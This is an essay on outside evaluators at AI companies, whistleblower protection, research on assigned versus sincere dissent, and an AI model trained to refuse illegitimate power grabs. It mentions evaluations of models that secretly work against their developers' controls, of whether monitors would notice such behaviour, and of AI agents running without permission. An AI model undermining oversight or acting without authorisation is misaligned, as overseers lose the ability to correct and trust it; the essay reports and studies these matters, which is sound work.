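Amodei wrote in his September essay on slowing AI development that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reports. OpenAI agreed within days that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Altman promised them "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

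In the negotiations that followed, the companies offered less. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals, which is a reasonable fear because some of the same nonprofits review both companies. But details of a model's training can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk, so whoever decides what is secret controls much of what the public learns.

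Anthropic chose two embedded evaluators: Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced models. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR; Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models.

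| Reviewer | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Safeguards, and whether models behave in line with human values | Like an employee's, with details unsettled at the announcement | Unsettled at the announcement |
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can remove limited kinds of information |
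| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls | Selected models and records, and staff whom OpenAI chooses | Two reports, after OpenAI's redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Saved versions of the model, and training, test and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own behaviour tests | A handful of models, selected tests and their records | Findings on released models only, after OpenAI's redactions |
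| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems that arise during training | "Deep access", not further defined | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

### Access to records and people

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the strongest of the six arrangements. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic gives the researchers work laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic also encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

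Anthropic compares this to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell, who works for the security firm Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison counts against the company, because big banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He is right that the reviewers will miss things, but a small team that chooses where to look can still deter a leader who can't know which record it will open next.

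Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI can also withhold material for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

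Mowshowitz reports that Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This rule guards against rumours, such as the several in Sutskever's memo on Altman. But it works better for facts about models than about people. A log can confirm what a model did, but if a manager quietly tells an engineer to stop writing down her concerns, no log will show it and she may be the only witness.

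OpenAI acknowledges that METR's first assessment at the company covers less than METR proposed. The assessment is limited to one training run, within which METR sets its own priorities. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company, and gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example.

Transluce has only six weeks, starting in early December, and OpenAI must approve the staff it sends. But it has the clearest procedure for handling refused access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the full, unredacted report. This gives the committee an account of the facts that management didn't write, though it would be more useful if the committee had its own staff to follow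 up.

### Payment and other business

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work. According to CNBC (2026), the company said that there was no settled system for funding evaluators and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Accenture and Anthropic's other business together is a bigger problem than the fee. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that they already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and that Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to corporate customers. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict of interest.

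Suppose Accenture earned $5 million from the review and $500 million from selling Anthropic's products. Its executives could afford to lose the review but not the sales, and Faculty's staff would know that. Faculty may well do honest work anyway, and its chief executive has said that evaluators are useful only if people trust their reports. A ban on other business with Anthropic during the review and for two years afterwards would remove most of the conflict of interest, but it would also rule out many of the firms large enough to do the work.

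METR and Transluce take no payment for their reviews. Donations fund METR, which announced in August that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, so it could survive losing access to a company. It still receives free use of models, and it admits that this gives it a reason to keep relations "cordial". It has also disclosed that it shares a building with some laboratory staff and that some of its people have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety consultant, told NPR that such ties are hard to avoid because people with the necessary expertise have usually met through work.

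Goodfire is the least like an outside check. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. He thinks its agreement with OpenAI looks like contract work. Helping OpenAI debug its training may make models safer without providing a check on the people who run the company.

### Publication and redaction

Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator. Those on the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those on the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Only METR is on the top tier so far. Anthropic can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of a model's architecture, but METR can describe what is missing and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves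 the right to approve reports by evaluators that are new to working with the company. If that applies to Faculty, the paid reviewer, then Faculty needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

Apollo's contract gives it a useful protection, because OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce has had to accept a serious restriction and cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A leader who wanted to use a powerful system in secret would choose a model of that kind. The Safety and Security Committee would still see the findings, so the restriction hurts the public more than the committee.

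### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

Critics of the November agreements mostly agree that OpenAI chose capable reviewers but gave them too little access or too narrow a task. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four reviewers seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, called METR's assignment extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step.

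OpenAI says that no standards exist for outside reviews and that it expects to deepen its relationships with reviewers. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Reviewers can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

Ahmad may be right about the tools, but Altman promised access like an employee's. Transluce, which has good reason to speak well of OpenAI, writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Altman's promise. It ties the reviews to the September White House accord, which calls for much less. The November agreements therefore don't meet the promise, although longer reviews with broader access still could. Transluce expects to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access,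 but the details of that access aren't final.

### The three dismissals

In October, while these contracts were under negotiation, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated "our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

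Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. He also said that in his last week he watched auditors bargain for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why the auditors had to do this after Altman's public commitment. OpenAI disputed the two men's account and said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to them.

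Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee who gives an evaluator a file without permission may break a written policy while helping a legitimate review. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, what the policy said, and whether OpenAI had overlooked similar sharing by others.

Whatever the reason, the dismissals probably make other employees more careful about what they tell reviewers. Legal protection for people who speak out would help, and so can the contract with the reviewers. It can list what staff may share without asking, and require the company to tell the reviewers before it dismisses anyone who has dealt with them and to let an independent lawyer examine the reasons. A company must still be able to dismiss someone who sells secrets to a rival, so the lawyer's review should take days rather than months.

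### What reviewers have found so far

An outside reviewer with no power to stop a company can still find flaws in its safety claims, as METR did in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in a February report that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model had a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The report also overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research itself.

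METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. A reviewer who could answer only yes or no would have had to answer yes, and readers would not have learned how weak the report's argument was. METR also published its original review alongside an updated one, so Anthropic could not remove the criticism from public view by improving the report.

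On 5 November, METR published its first results from a much deeper look inside Anthropic. Its staff had spent 11 weeks there, from August to October, and interviewed about 15 people. This was the equivalent of about two and a half people working there full-time. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely because AI was helping with the research.

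Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that this work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Its terms were also weaker, because they let Anthropic remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the removals made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other companies go faster. METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. METR's first report under the October terms will show whether the narrower list of permitted redactions makes a difference.

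Outsiders still learned things from the report that they could not have found out alone. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR identified three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. A leader who wanted to keep the strongest system for himself would first have to hide its existence from reviewers like these.

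In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". This matched its central estimate in the private version, which was just under two, but left out its statement that a figure above two was plausible.

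Those findings matter because Anthropic's policy sets duties that apply once its models dramatically speed up research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that on her reading the company had already passed that point. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models 25 days after METR's report, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the report influenced the pause.

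### How reviewers come to depend on the company

In early 2026, METR examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without permission. The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier agreements. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about the pressure on the group, explaining that its need for good relations with the companies affected both the design of the exercise and many smaller decisions.

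Any company could leave the exercise partway through without METR telling the public. METR was slow to challenge redactions and did not always mention those it judged to make little difference to its conclusions. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main question.

Each of these choices is defensible, and METR stands by its conclusions. Careful reviewers should leave out claims they can't support. But METR was more cautious partly because it wanted the companies to invite it back, and readers can't tell what it left out for that reason. This is a mild form of capture, even though the companies didn't pay METR.

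The same pressure affected the review of the Hugging Face break-in by METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit. The reviewers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They disclosed that they had edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and that they had worried about deterring other companies from inviting outsiders after an accident. Because they had so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they acknowledged that the agents had worse judgement than human researchers.

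Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now heads the public benefit corporation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A company can replace an evaluator or do without one, but evaluators have only a few companies worth studying. A fixed three-year term that the company could not end because of a critical report would reduce this dependence more than another promise of editorial freedom. So would a rule requiring the evaluator to announce a company's early withdrawal the same day.

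### What the accord and the state laws add

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, includes a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The one-page accord is voluntary and doesn't specify how reviewers should work, so a company could satisfy the pledge with almost any of the contracts above.

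Some US states are moving towards licensed reviewers. In September, California's governor signed one bill that sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a state register of AI auditors, CNBC reports. Connecticut and Virginia have taken similar steps. The policy nonprofit Fathom made the original proposal, in which a government would license these organisations to test whether companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight the reviewers could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping".

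Licensing could make reviewers more independent if the state withdrew licences from those who hid conflicts of interest. It would do much less for access, because a licensed auditor still needs the company's invitation unless a law obliges the company to open its records. Around the time of the accord, NPR reported that no law required outside evaluations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks only a legal duty would change the balance, because for now the companies "have all the bargaining power".

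### The leader's own conduct

Nearly all of these reviews examine models and the company's claims about their safety. Apollo will test four claims about what training encourages, what tests bring out, what models do inside the company, and whether monitors would notice, but none about what Altman tells his directors. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four OpenAI reviews is mainly meant to check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. METR's remit at Anthropic also covers safety practices and incidents, which brings it closer to individuals' decisions.

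A reviewer may come across evidence about the leader anyway. If METR finds a failed test that the directors never saw, the directors can ask who kept it from them. But that discovery would be luck, because the reviewers have no instruction to compare test records with board papers. They would be even less likely to notice that the leader had frozen out a critic, since he can do that without leaving a trace in a training log.

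So far, most of the evidence about Altman's honesty has come from lawsuits, where lawyers can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Murati and Sutskever described his conduct as part of Musk's lawsuit, not to an evaluator. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That case may reveal more about how the company's leaders behave than any of the four reviews. But lawsuits are slow and usually start after the harm is done.

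A designer could therefore appoint a second, smaller team to review conduct. Every three months, the team would check a few of the leader's statements to the directors against the original records. It would also interview everyone who had left a safety job and keep a list of who can use unreleased models. An employment lawyer and an experienced investigator would suit this work better than two more machine-learning researchers.

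This team should be separate from the people who test models, because engineers may talk less freely to a tester who is also investigating their boss. It should give the leader a chance to reply and then report to the independent directors rather than publicly, since publishing an unproven accusation could ruin an honest person. If the team finds that the leader told the directors a model had passed a test that nobody ran, the directors will have a document, a date and a witness as evidence.

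## Appointing dissenters and protecting those who object

The witness in that example has to be willing to speak against the person who controls her career. A company can try to produce objections by appointing a dissenter, who argues against the prevailing view whether or not he shares the objection. It can also protect authentic dissent, which comes from people who mean what they say. Supporters of appointing a dissenter hope it is more comfortable for everyone, because nobody will take a role-player's criticism personally. Most of the newer experiments favour authentic dissent.

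### Assigned and sincere critics in experiments

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before she ran the experiment she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Groups of four, separated by partitions and communicating by computer, had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case. The options ranged from at most $75,000 to more than $525,000, and everyone initially favored less than $150,000.

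Each participant read only messages that the researchers had written in advance. On the first ballot, she learned that two of the others agreed with her. The third either agreed too, sincerely wanted a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere critic and the devil's advocate used the same words.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere critic had more ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts defending their first position, as if to convince themselves they had been right.

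*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and one member was an accomplice typing from a script. In three versions, the others knew she was playing devil's advocate. They either did not know her own view, knew it was the opposite of what she argued, or knew it was the same. In the fourth version, she held the view and nobody had asked her to argue for it.

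Participants who faced the fourth critic thought of more solutions afterwards, and more creative ones. None of the three devil's advocates had this effect, even the one who believed what she typed. Nemeth suggests that people listen differently to someone who is playing a role, since they can't hope to change her mind.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option, apparently because it affected members' confidence.

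An assigned critic may still be useful where people already disagree. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three divided money between two alternatives over several rounds. Groups that had both a real disagreement and a devil's advocate tended less to keep backing a losing choice. Perhaps the devil's advocate kept members arguing when they would otherwise have stopped out of politeness.

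### The case for assigned critics

Older research was more favourable to the devil's advocate. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments as evidence that people make better judgements with a devil's advocate. In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad (2019) reviewed 52 studies published over fifty years. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while studies inside organisations gave more support to dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also has to propose a rival plan.

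Schwenk and Nemeth can both be right if a sincere critic is best and an assigned one is still better than none. Schwenk mainly asked whether an assigned critic is better than taking an expert's recommendation unchallenged, while Nemeth asked whether an assigned critic is as good as a sincere one. But they measured different things. A person can list more thoughts on both sides of a question and still give the wrong answer, so Nemeth's results don't prove that sincere dissent leads to better decisions.

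Playing devil's advocate is also unpleasant. Popular Science's *Does playing devil's advocate do more harm than good?* describes a 2014 study by Jeremy Jamieson and colleagues, who assigned people to give others negative feedback. The critics felt their self-esteem and sense of belonging were under threat and became overly conciliatory, while the people they criticised felt bullied. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, adds that a devil's advocate has little to gain from pressing a point. A leader who appoints one may therefore get weak criticism and still resent it.

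### From a small-group task to a leader who controls careers

Nobody in these experiments could fire anyone else. Nemeth's participants exchanged computer messages about a case that would not affect them, whereas an engineer who contradicts her chief executive may lose her salary, her shares and her references. Fjermestad notes that the experiments mostly used students and left out leadership. They also tested errors of judgement, not dishonesty.

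*Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* comes a little closer to the leader's case. The experiment put 96 people in groups of four, with three randomly assigned as seniors and one as a junior. An AI system joined the discussion. In one condition it only raised its own counterarguments. In another the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and mixed in with its own points so that the seniors couldn't tell which were hers.

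The AI's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere and left people more satisfied. When juniors could send messages through the AI, they took part more but felt less safe. A junior may have worried that the seniors would guess who had made an unusual point, since she was the only junior in the group. Similarly, if only three people at an AI company had seen a failed test, reporting it anonymously would give them very little protection.

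So the experiments probably make sincere dissent look easier to get than it is at work, and they may make the assigned role look less useful. In a laboratory, anyone can disagree without consequences, so a role adds nothing to a person's freedom to speak. In a company, it gives a nervous employee an excuse to object. The leader may think her disloyal if she objects unprompted, but he has less reason to if it is her turn to object. None of these experiments tested this, but two old institutions relied on it.

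### The promoter of the faith

In 1587 Pope Sixtus V established the post of promoter of the faith, which people soon called the devil's advocate. When the Catholic Church considered declaring someone a saint, this lawyer argued against it. He looked for flaws in the candidate's character and for other explanations of the supposed miracles. Because the rules required an opponent in every case, opposing a popular candidate didn't mark him as an enemy of the candidate or the pope.

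In *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*, John Paul II (1983) kept the promoter's title but changed the work, though many accounts say that the Church abolished the post that year. The promoter now chairs the meeting of theologians who consider the case, votes in it and writes the report on it. He then attends the meeting of cardinals and bishops as an expert. Other officials, called relators, prepare the case with help from outside scholars. No article requires the promoter to argue against the candidate, which used to be his job.

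The 483 saints John Paul II declared during his papacy are poor evidence of what happens when a devil's advocate is removed, though people sometimes cite the total as proof. He often canonised large groups at once, such as 103 Korean martyrs in 1984, and the 1983 law simplified the whole procedure at the bishops' request. Stricter examination by historians could also have replaced some of the old promoter's work. The law is better evidence of how easily the leader could remove the opposition, since the pope, who makes the final decision on saints, also wrote the new rules by himself.

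The Church later invited a sincere critic, the writer Christopher Hitchens, to give evidence against Mother Teresa, whom he had called a fraud. It decided that his argument was irrelevant, though Nemeth suspects that answering him made the examination more careful. Hitchens was a witness in only one case and had no vote.

### Israel's devil's-advocate unit

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel, although Israel's intelligence service had seen many of the signs. Its analysts had decided that war was unlikely and interpreted new evidence to fit that view. Afterwards, military intelligence set up a small unit to challenge official assessments in writing. The Right Questions (2026) gives the unit's informal name as *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for "the opposite appears to be true."

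The unit had most of the features a designer would want. Yosef Kuperwasser, who once headed the research division of Israeli military intelligence, described it in a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution. Its officers were experienced and respected by other analysts, and their memos went directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers. Separately, any analyst who disagreed with his own department could write a memo saying so.

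On 7 October 2023, Hamas led an attack from Gaza that killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Israeli news organisations later reported that the unit's head had warned senior officials in writing more than once in the weeks before the attack, questioning the prevailing belief that Hamas was deterred and did not want a major conflict. The warnings reached people with the power to act, but the official assessment did not change. Those reports don't show that the unit predicted the date or form of the attack, so they don't prove that heeding its warnings would have prevented it.

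A permanent critic has a problem that better access can't solve. Suppose that 5% of a leader's decisions are dangerous, and that a sincere colleague objects to 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the rest. If she objects to a decision, the probability that it is dangerous rises to

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 32%.

A critic whose job is to object to everything objects to safe decisions as often as to dangerous ones. If a decision had a 5% chance of being dangerous before he objected, it still has a 5% chance afterward. He can change minds only with the evidence in his memo, and busy officials may not read it closely if they got a similar one last month.

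Israel also had sincere dissenters. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence agency had warned in July that a Hamas exercise closely matched a detailed attack plan Israel already had. When a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary, the analyst replied that it was not, and some colleagues supported her. She was sincere and persistent, as Nemeth recommends, but nobody above her had to answer her or explain to someone else why she was wrong.

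### The toe-holder

Owen, who described hubris in office, recommends a more personal safeguard. He thinks a leader needs a "toe-holder", a trusted companion who tells him the truth and keeps him in touch with ordinary life. The word comes from Louis Howe, an adviser to Franklin Roosevelt, who used it to describe himself. Howe had known Roosevelt for two decades before Roosevelt became president, and still called him Franklin in the White House.

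A toe-holder can raise matters that no committee would put in its minutes. In June 1940, Clementine Churchill wrote to her husband Winston, the new British prime minister, that his manner had grown harsher and that his staff might come to dislike him. She had heard this from a man in his circle who, though a devoted friend of his, preferred to tell her rather than him.

The leader can drop a toe-holder, like any private adviser, just when he most needs one, or the toe-holder may die. Howe died in April 1936, and the following February Roosevelt surprised his own party with a plan to add judges to the Supreme Court, which Congress rejected. Nobody can know whether Howe would have talked him out of it.

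Friendship creates a second weakness, because a companion of twenty years may share the leader's assumptions or excuse his faults. A leader should have a toe-holder if he can find one, but outsiders should not count the toe-holder when they judge how well others can check him. The leader can easily improve the arrangement by giving the toe-holder an independent director's private number, with permission to use it if the leader stops listening.

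### A procedure for dissent

In Nemeth's second study, a critic who believed her own argument lost her advantage once the experimenter asked her to play devil's advocate. The company should therefore look for someone who already disagrees and protect her, without assigning her that role.

For example, a leader might want to let a new model manage the company's own servers. Two weeks before the decision, 12 senior engineers and managers each write down privately whether they agree, and why. They send their answers to a secretary who works for the independent directors. Ten agree and two don't. The secretary asks one of the two whether she will present her objection under her own name, and she may decline. The secretary chooses the dissenter because the leader would be tempted to pick the milder of the two.

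Sometimes nobody will disagree, either because the plan is good or because people are afraid. The secretary can then bring in an outsider or have the plan's supporters argue against it in writing. In a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm whose staff, after choosing a stock, spend several days writing pages on why the choice is wrong and then answer questions about them. Nemeth, a strong critic of role-play, compares this to a clone of authentic dissent. The effort seems to matter, since ten minutes of playing devil's advocate doesn't force anyone to look for new evidence.

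The dissenter needs job security and access before she speaks. For a set period, for example two years, nobody should be able to dismiss her, move her or cut her pay without the independent directors' consent. The directors should also review her promotions, because a leader can punish her by never giving her an interesting project again. She should see the same records as the people who support the plan, and be able to speak to the directors without the leader present. Someone who expects to lose his job for poor work might invent an objection to get this protection, so the directors must still be able to approve a dismissal if the company has evidence of poor work that predates the objection.

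The leader then has to answer her in writing within a week. He first restates her objection in words she accepts as fair, then says why he disagrees and what evidence would change his mind. The directors receive both documents. The Israeli analyst lacked this step. A leader could still write a polite, empty answer, but the directors would see that it was empty.

The role of dissenter should rotate, with a new search for each major decision. That way, colleagues can't dismiss every objection as coming from the usual person, and no employee has to spend years as the office critic. A dissenter's protection should continue after her turn ends, since a leader could otherwise wait until then to retaliate.

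Finally, someone other than the leader should keep a record of each objection, its date, the probability and size of the harm it predicted, and what happened. A person who said there was a 10% chance of disaster wasn't wrong merely because no disaster followed, so she can only be judged fairly over many predictions. She also doesn't need to be right often to be useful. If each objection takes two days to answer and one in ten prevents a mistake that would take a year to repair, ten objections take 20 days and save a year. The record also lets the directors see what happened to the people who turned out to be right.

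### Protection from reprisal

A company can follow this procedure for years and then drop it when it is needed, so employees also need protection that the leader can't withdraw. In the best-known example of a company doing the opposite, Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising it, or even mentioning that the agreements existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and later said the shares had made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

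Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI similar powers, though he may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from them within days. A threat can silence people even if no one carries it out, so it is only a partial defence that OpenAI never took the shares.

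A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop banning criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous channel to directors, regulators and an independent expert body, and to let staff speak openly as long as they protected trade secrets. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public with confidential information about risks after those channels had failed.

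California adopted part of this in SB 53, a law signed in September 2025 that took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the report is true. If she shows that it contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

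The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, tell each person who reports a concern what they are doing about it every month, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. Officers and directors do not receive reports that accuse them under this rule. This is a useful protection when the report accuses the leader, who would otherwise learn of it along with the board.

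The law covers much less than the 2024 letter asked for, as these examples show.

| What the employee does | Protection under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| A safety tester warns the state attorney general of a catastrophic danger | Yes, if she has reasonable cause |
| She gives the same warning to a manager with authority over her | Yes |
| She tells a journalist | No |
| She tells an embedded evaluator | Apparently not, because the law does not list outside evaluators |
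| An accountant, whose job has nothing to do with safety, reports the danger | No, though other laws may help if the conduct is illegal |
| A tester reports that the leader lied to his directors about a harmless model | Only if the lie also broke the law |

The fourth row matters most for the reviews described earlier, since two of the safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 believed the real reason was their contact with outside evaluators. Legislators could protect such contact by adding independent evaluators to the list of people an employee may tell. Until then, only the company's own contract can protect it.

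European law is broader in some respects. Since August 2026, the EU's directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of its AI Act. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and it protects people who go public if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the danger is imminent. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 to protect employees and contractors who report serious AI dangers, even if no one has broken the law.

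All these laws work slowly. An engineer who wins her case three years after losing her job may recover her pay, but by then the model has been on sale for three years and her former colleagues have learned that objecting can get them fired. A legal fund that paid her salary during the case would help, if someone other than the leader controlled it.

### A model trained to refuse its maker

Leaders now depend on employees who can refuse, but AI may soon do much of those employees' work. Anthropic has tried to keep some of that restraint by training its model, Claude, to refuse as well. In January 2026 the company published a constitution, which describes the character and behaviour it wants Claude to have and which it uses in training. According to the constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic", just as a soldier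 might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

Historically, people who seized power have needed soldiers, officials and clerks to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. If AI systems replace those workers, that obstacle disappears unless the systems refuse too. The constitution directs Claude to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to courts, elections or similar checks, and whether people are acting openly. The most extreme cases, such as helping a group seize absolute control of society, are on a short list of things Claude should never do, whatever the argument.

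A model of this kind has some advantages over a human dissenter. It doesn't depend on a salary or own shares, and a leader can't befriend it over twenty years. But it has only the information he gives it. He could divide a harmful plan into tasks that each look harmless, or describe a purge of his critics as a routine reorganisation. An employee who overheard colleagues talking might see through this more easily.

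The constitution also limits how Claude may object. Claude may refuse openly, as a conscientious objector does, but it should not deceive its overseers, sabotage the work or resist retraining. For now, it should also practically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, because Anthropic doesn't yet consider Claude's judgement good enough. This caution is reasonable, since a model that acted on a mistaken suspicion could do serious harm, and one that fought its overseers would be dangerous in itself. But it means the directors may never hear about a request that Claude refused.

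The weakest point of an AI model's refusal as a check is that the leader may be able to remove it. Anthropic writes Claude's constitution, trains the model on it and can change both. The document says that it will probably change, and it covers only the general-access versions of Claude, not some models that Anthropic trains for special purposes. A leader who met a refusal could ask for a version without it. He would need engineers to build it, and some might object, but he would need far fewer people than the plan itself once required. Anthropic says that it has internal safeguards against misuse of its training process, but that assurance comes from the company that the refusal is supposed to restrain.

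The company could make the refusal harder to remove by treating that part of the text like any other commitment. Weakening it could require the consent of Anthropic's trust and a period of public notice, and the rule could cover every model the company trains, including those it never releases. Each refused request of this kind could also go automatically to an independent director, so the leader would know before asking that someone outside his command would read the request.

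## Testing whether the check would work

An independent director who hears that an AI model has refused the leader's request may still do nothing, and her title is not enough to tell whether she would act. An evaluator can learn a good deal about this before a crisis. The evaluator might be a regulator, an investor, a prospective board member, or a consultant the leader has hired to find out whether he has really limited himself.

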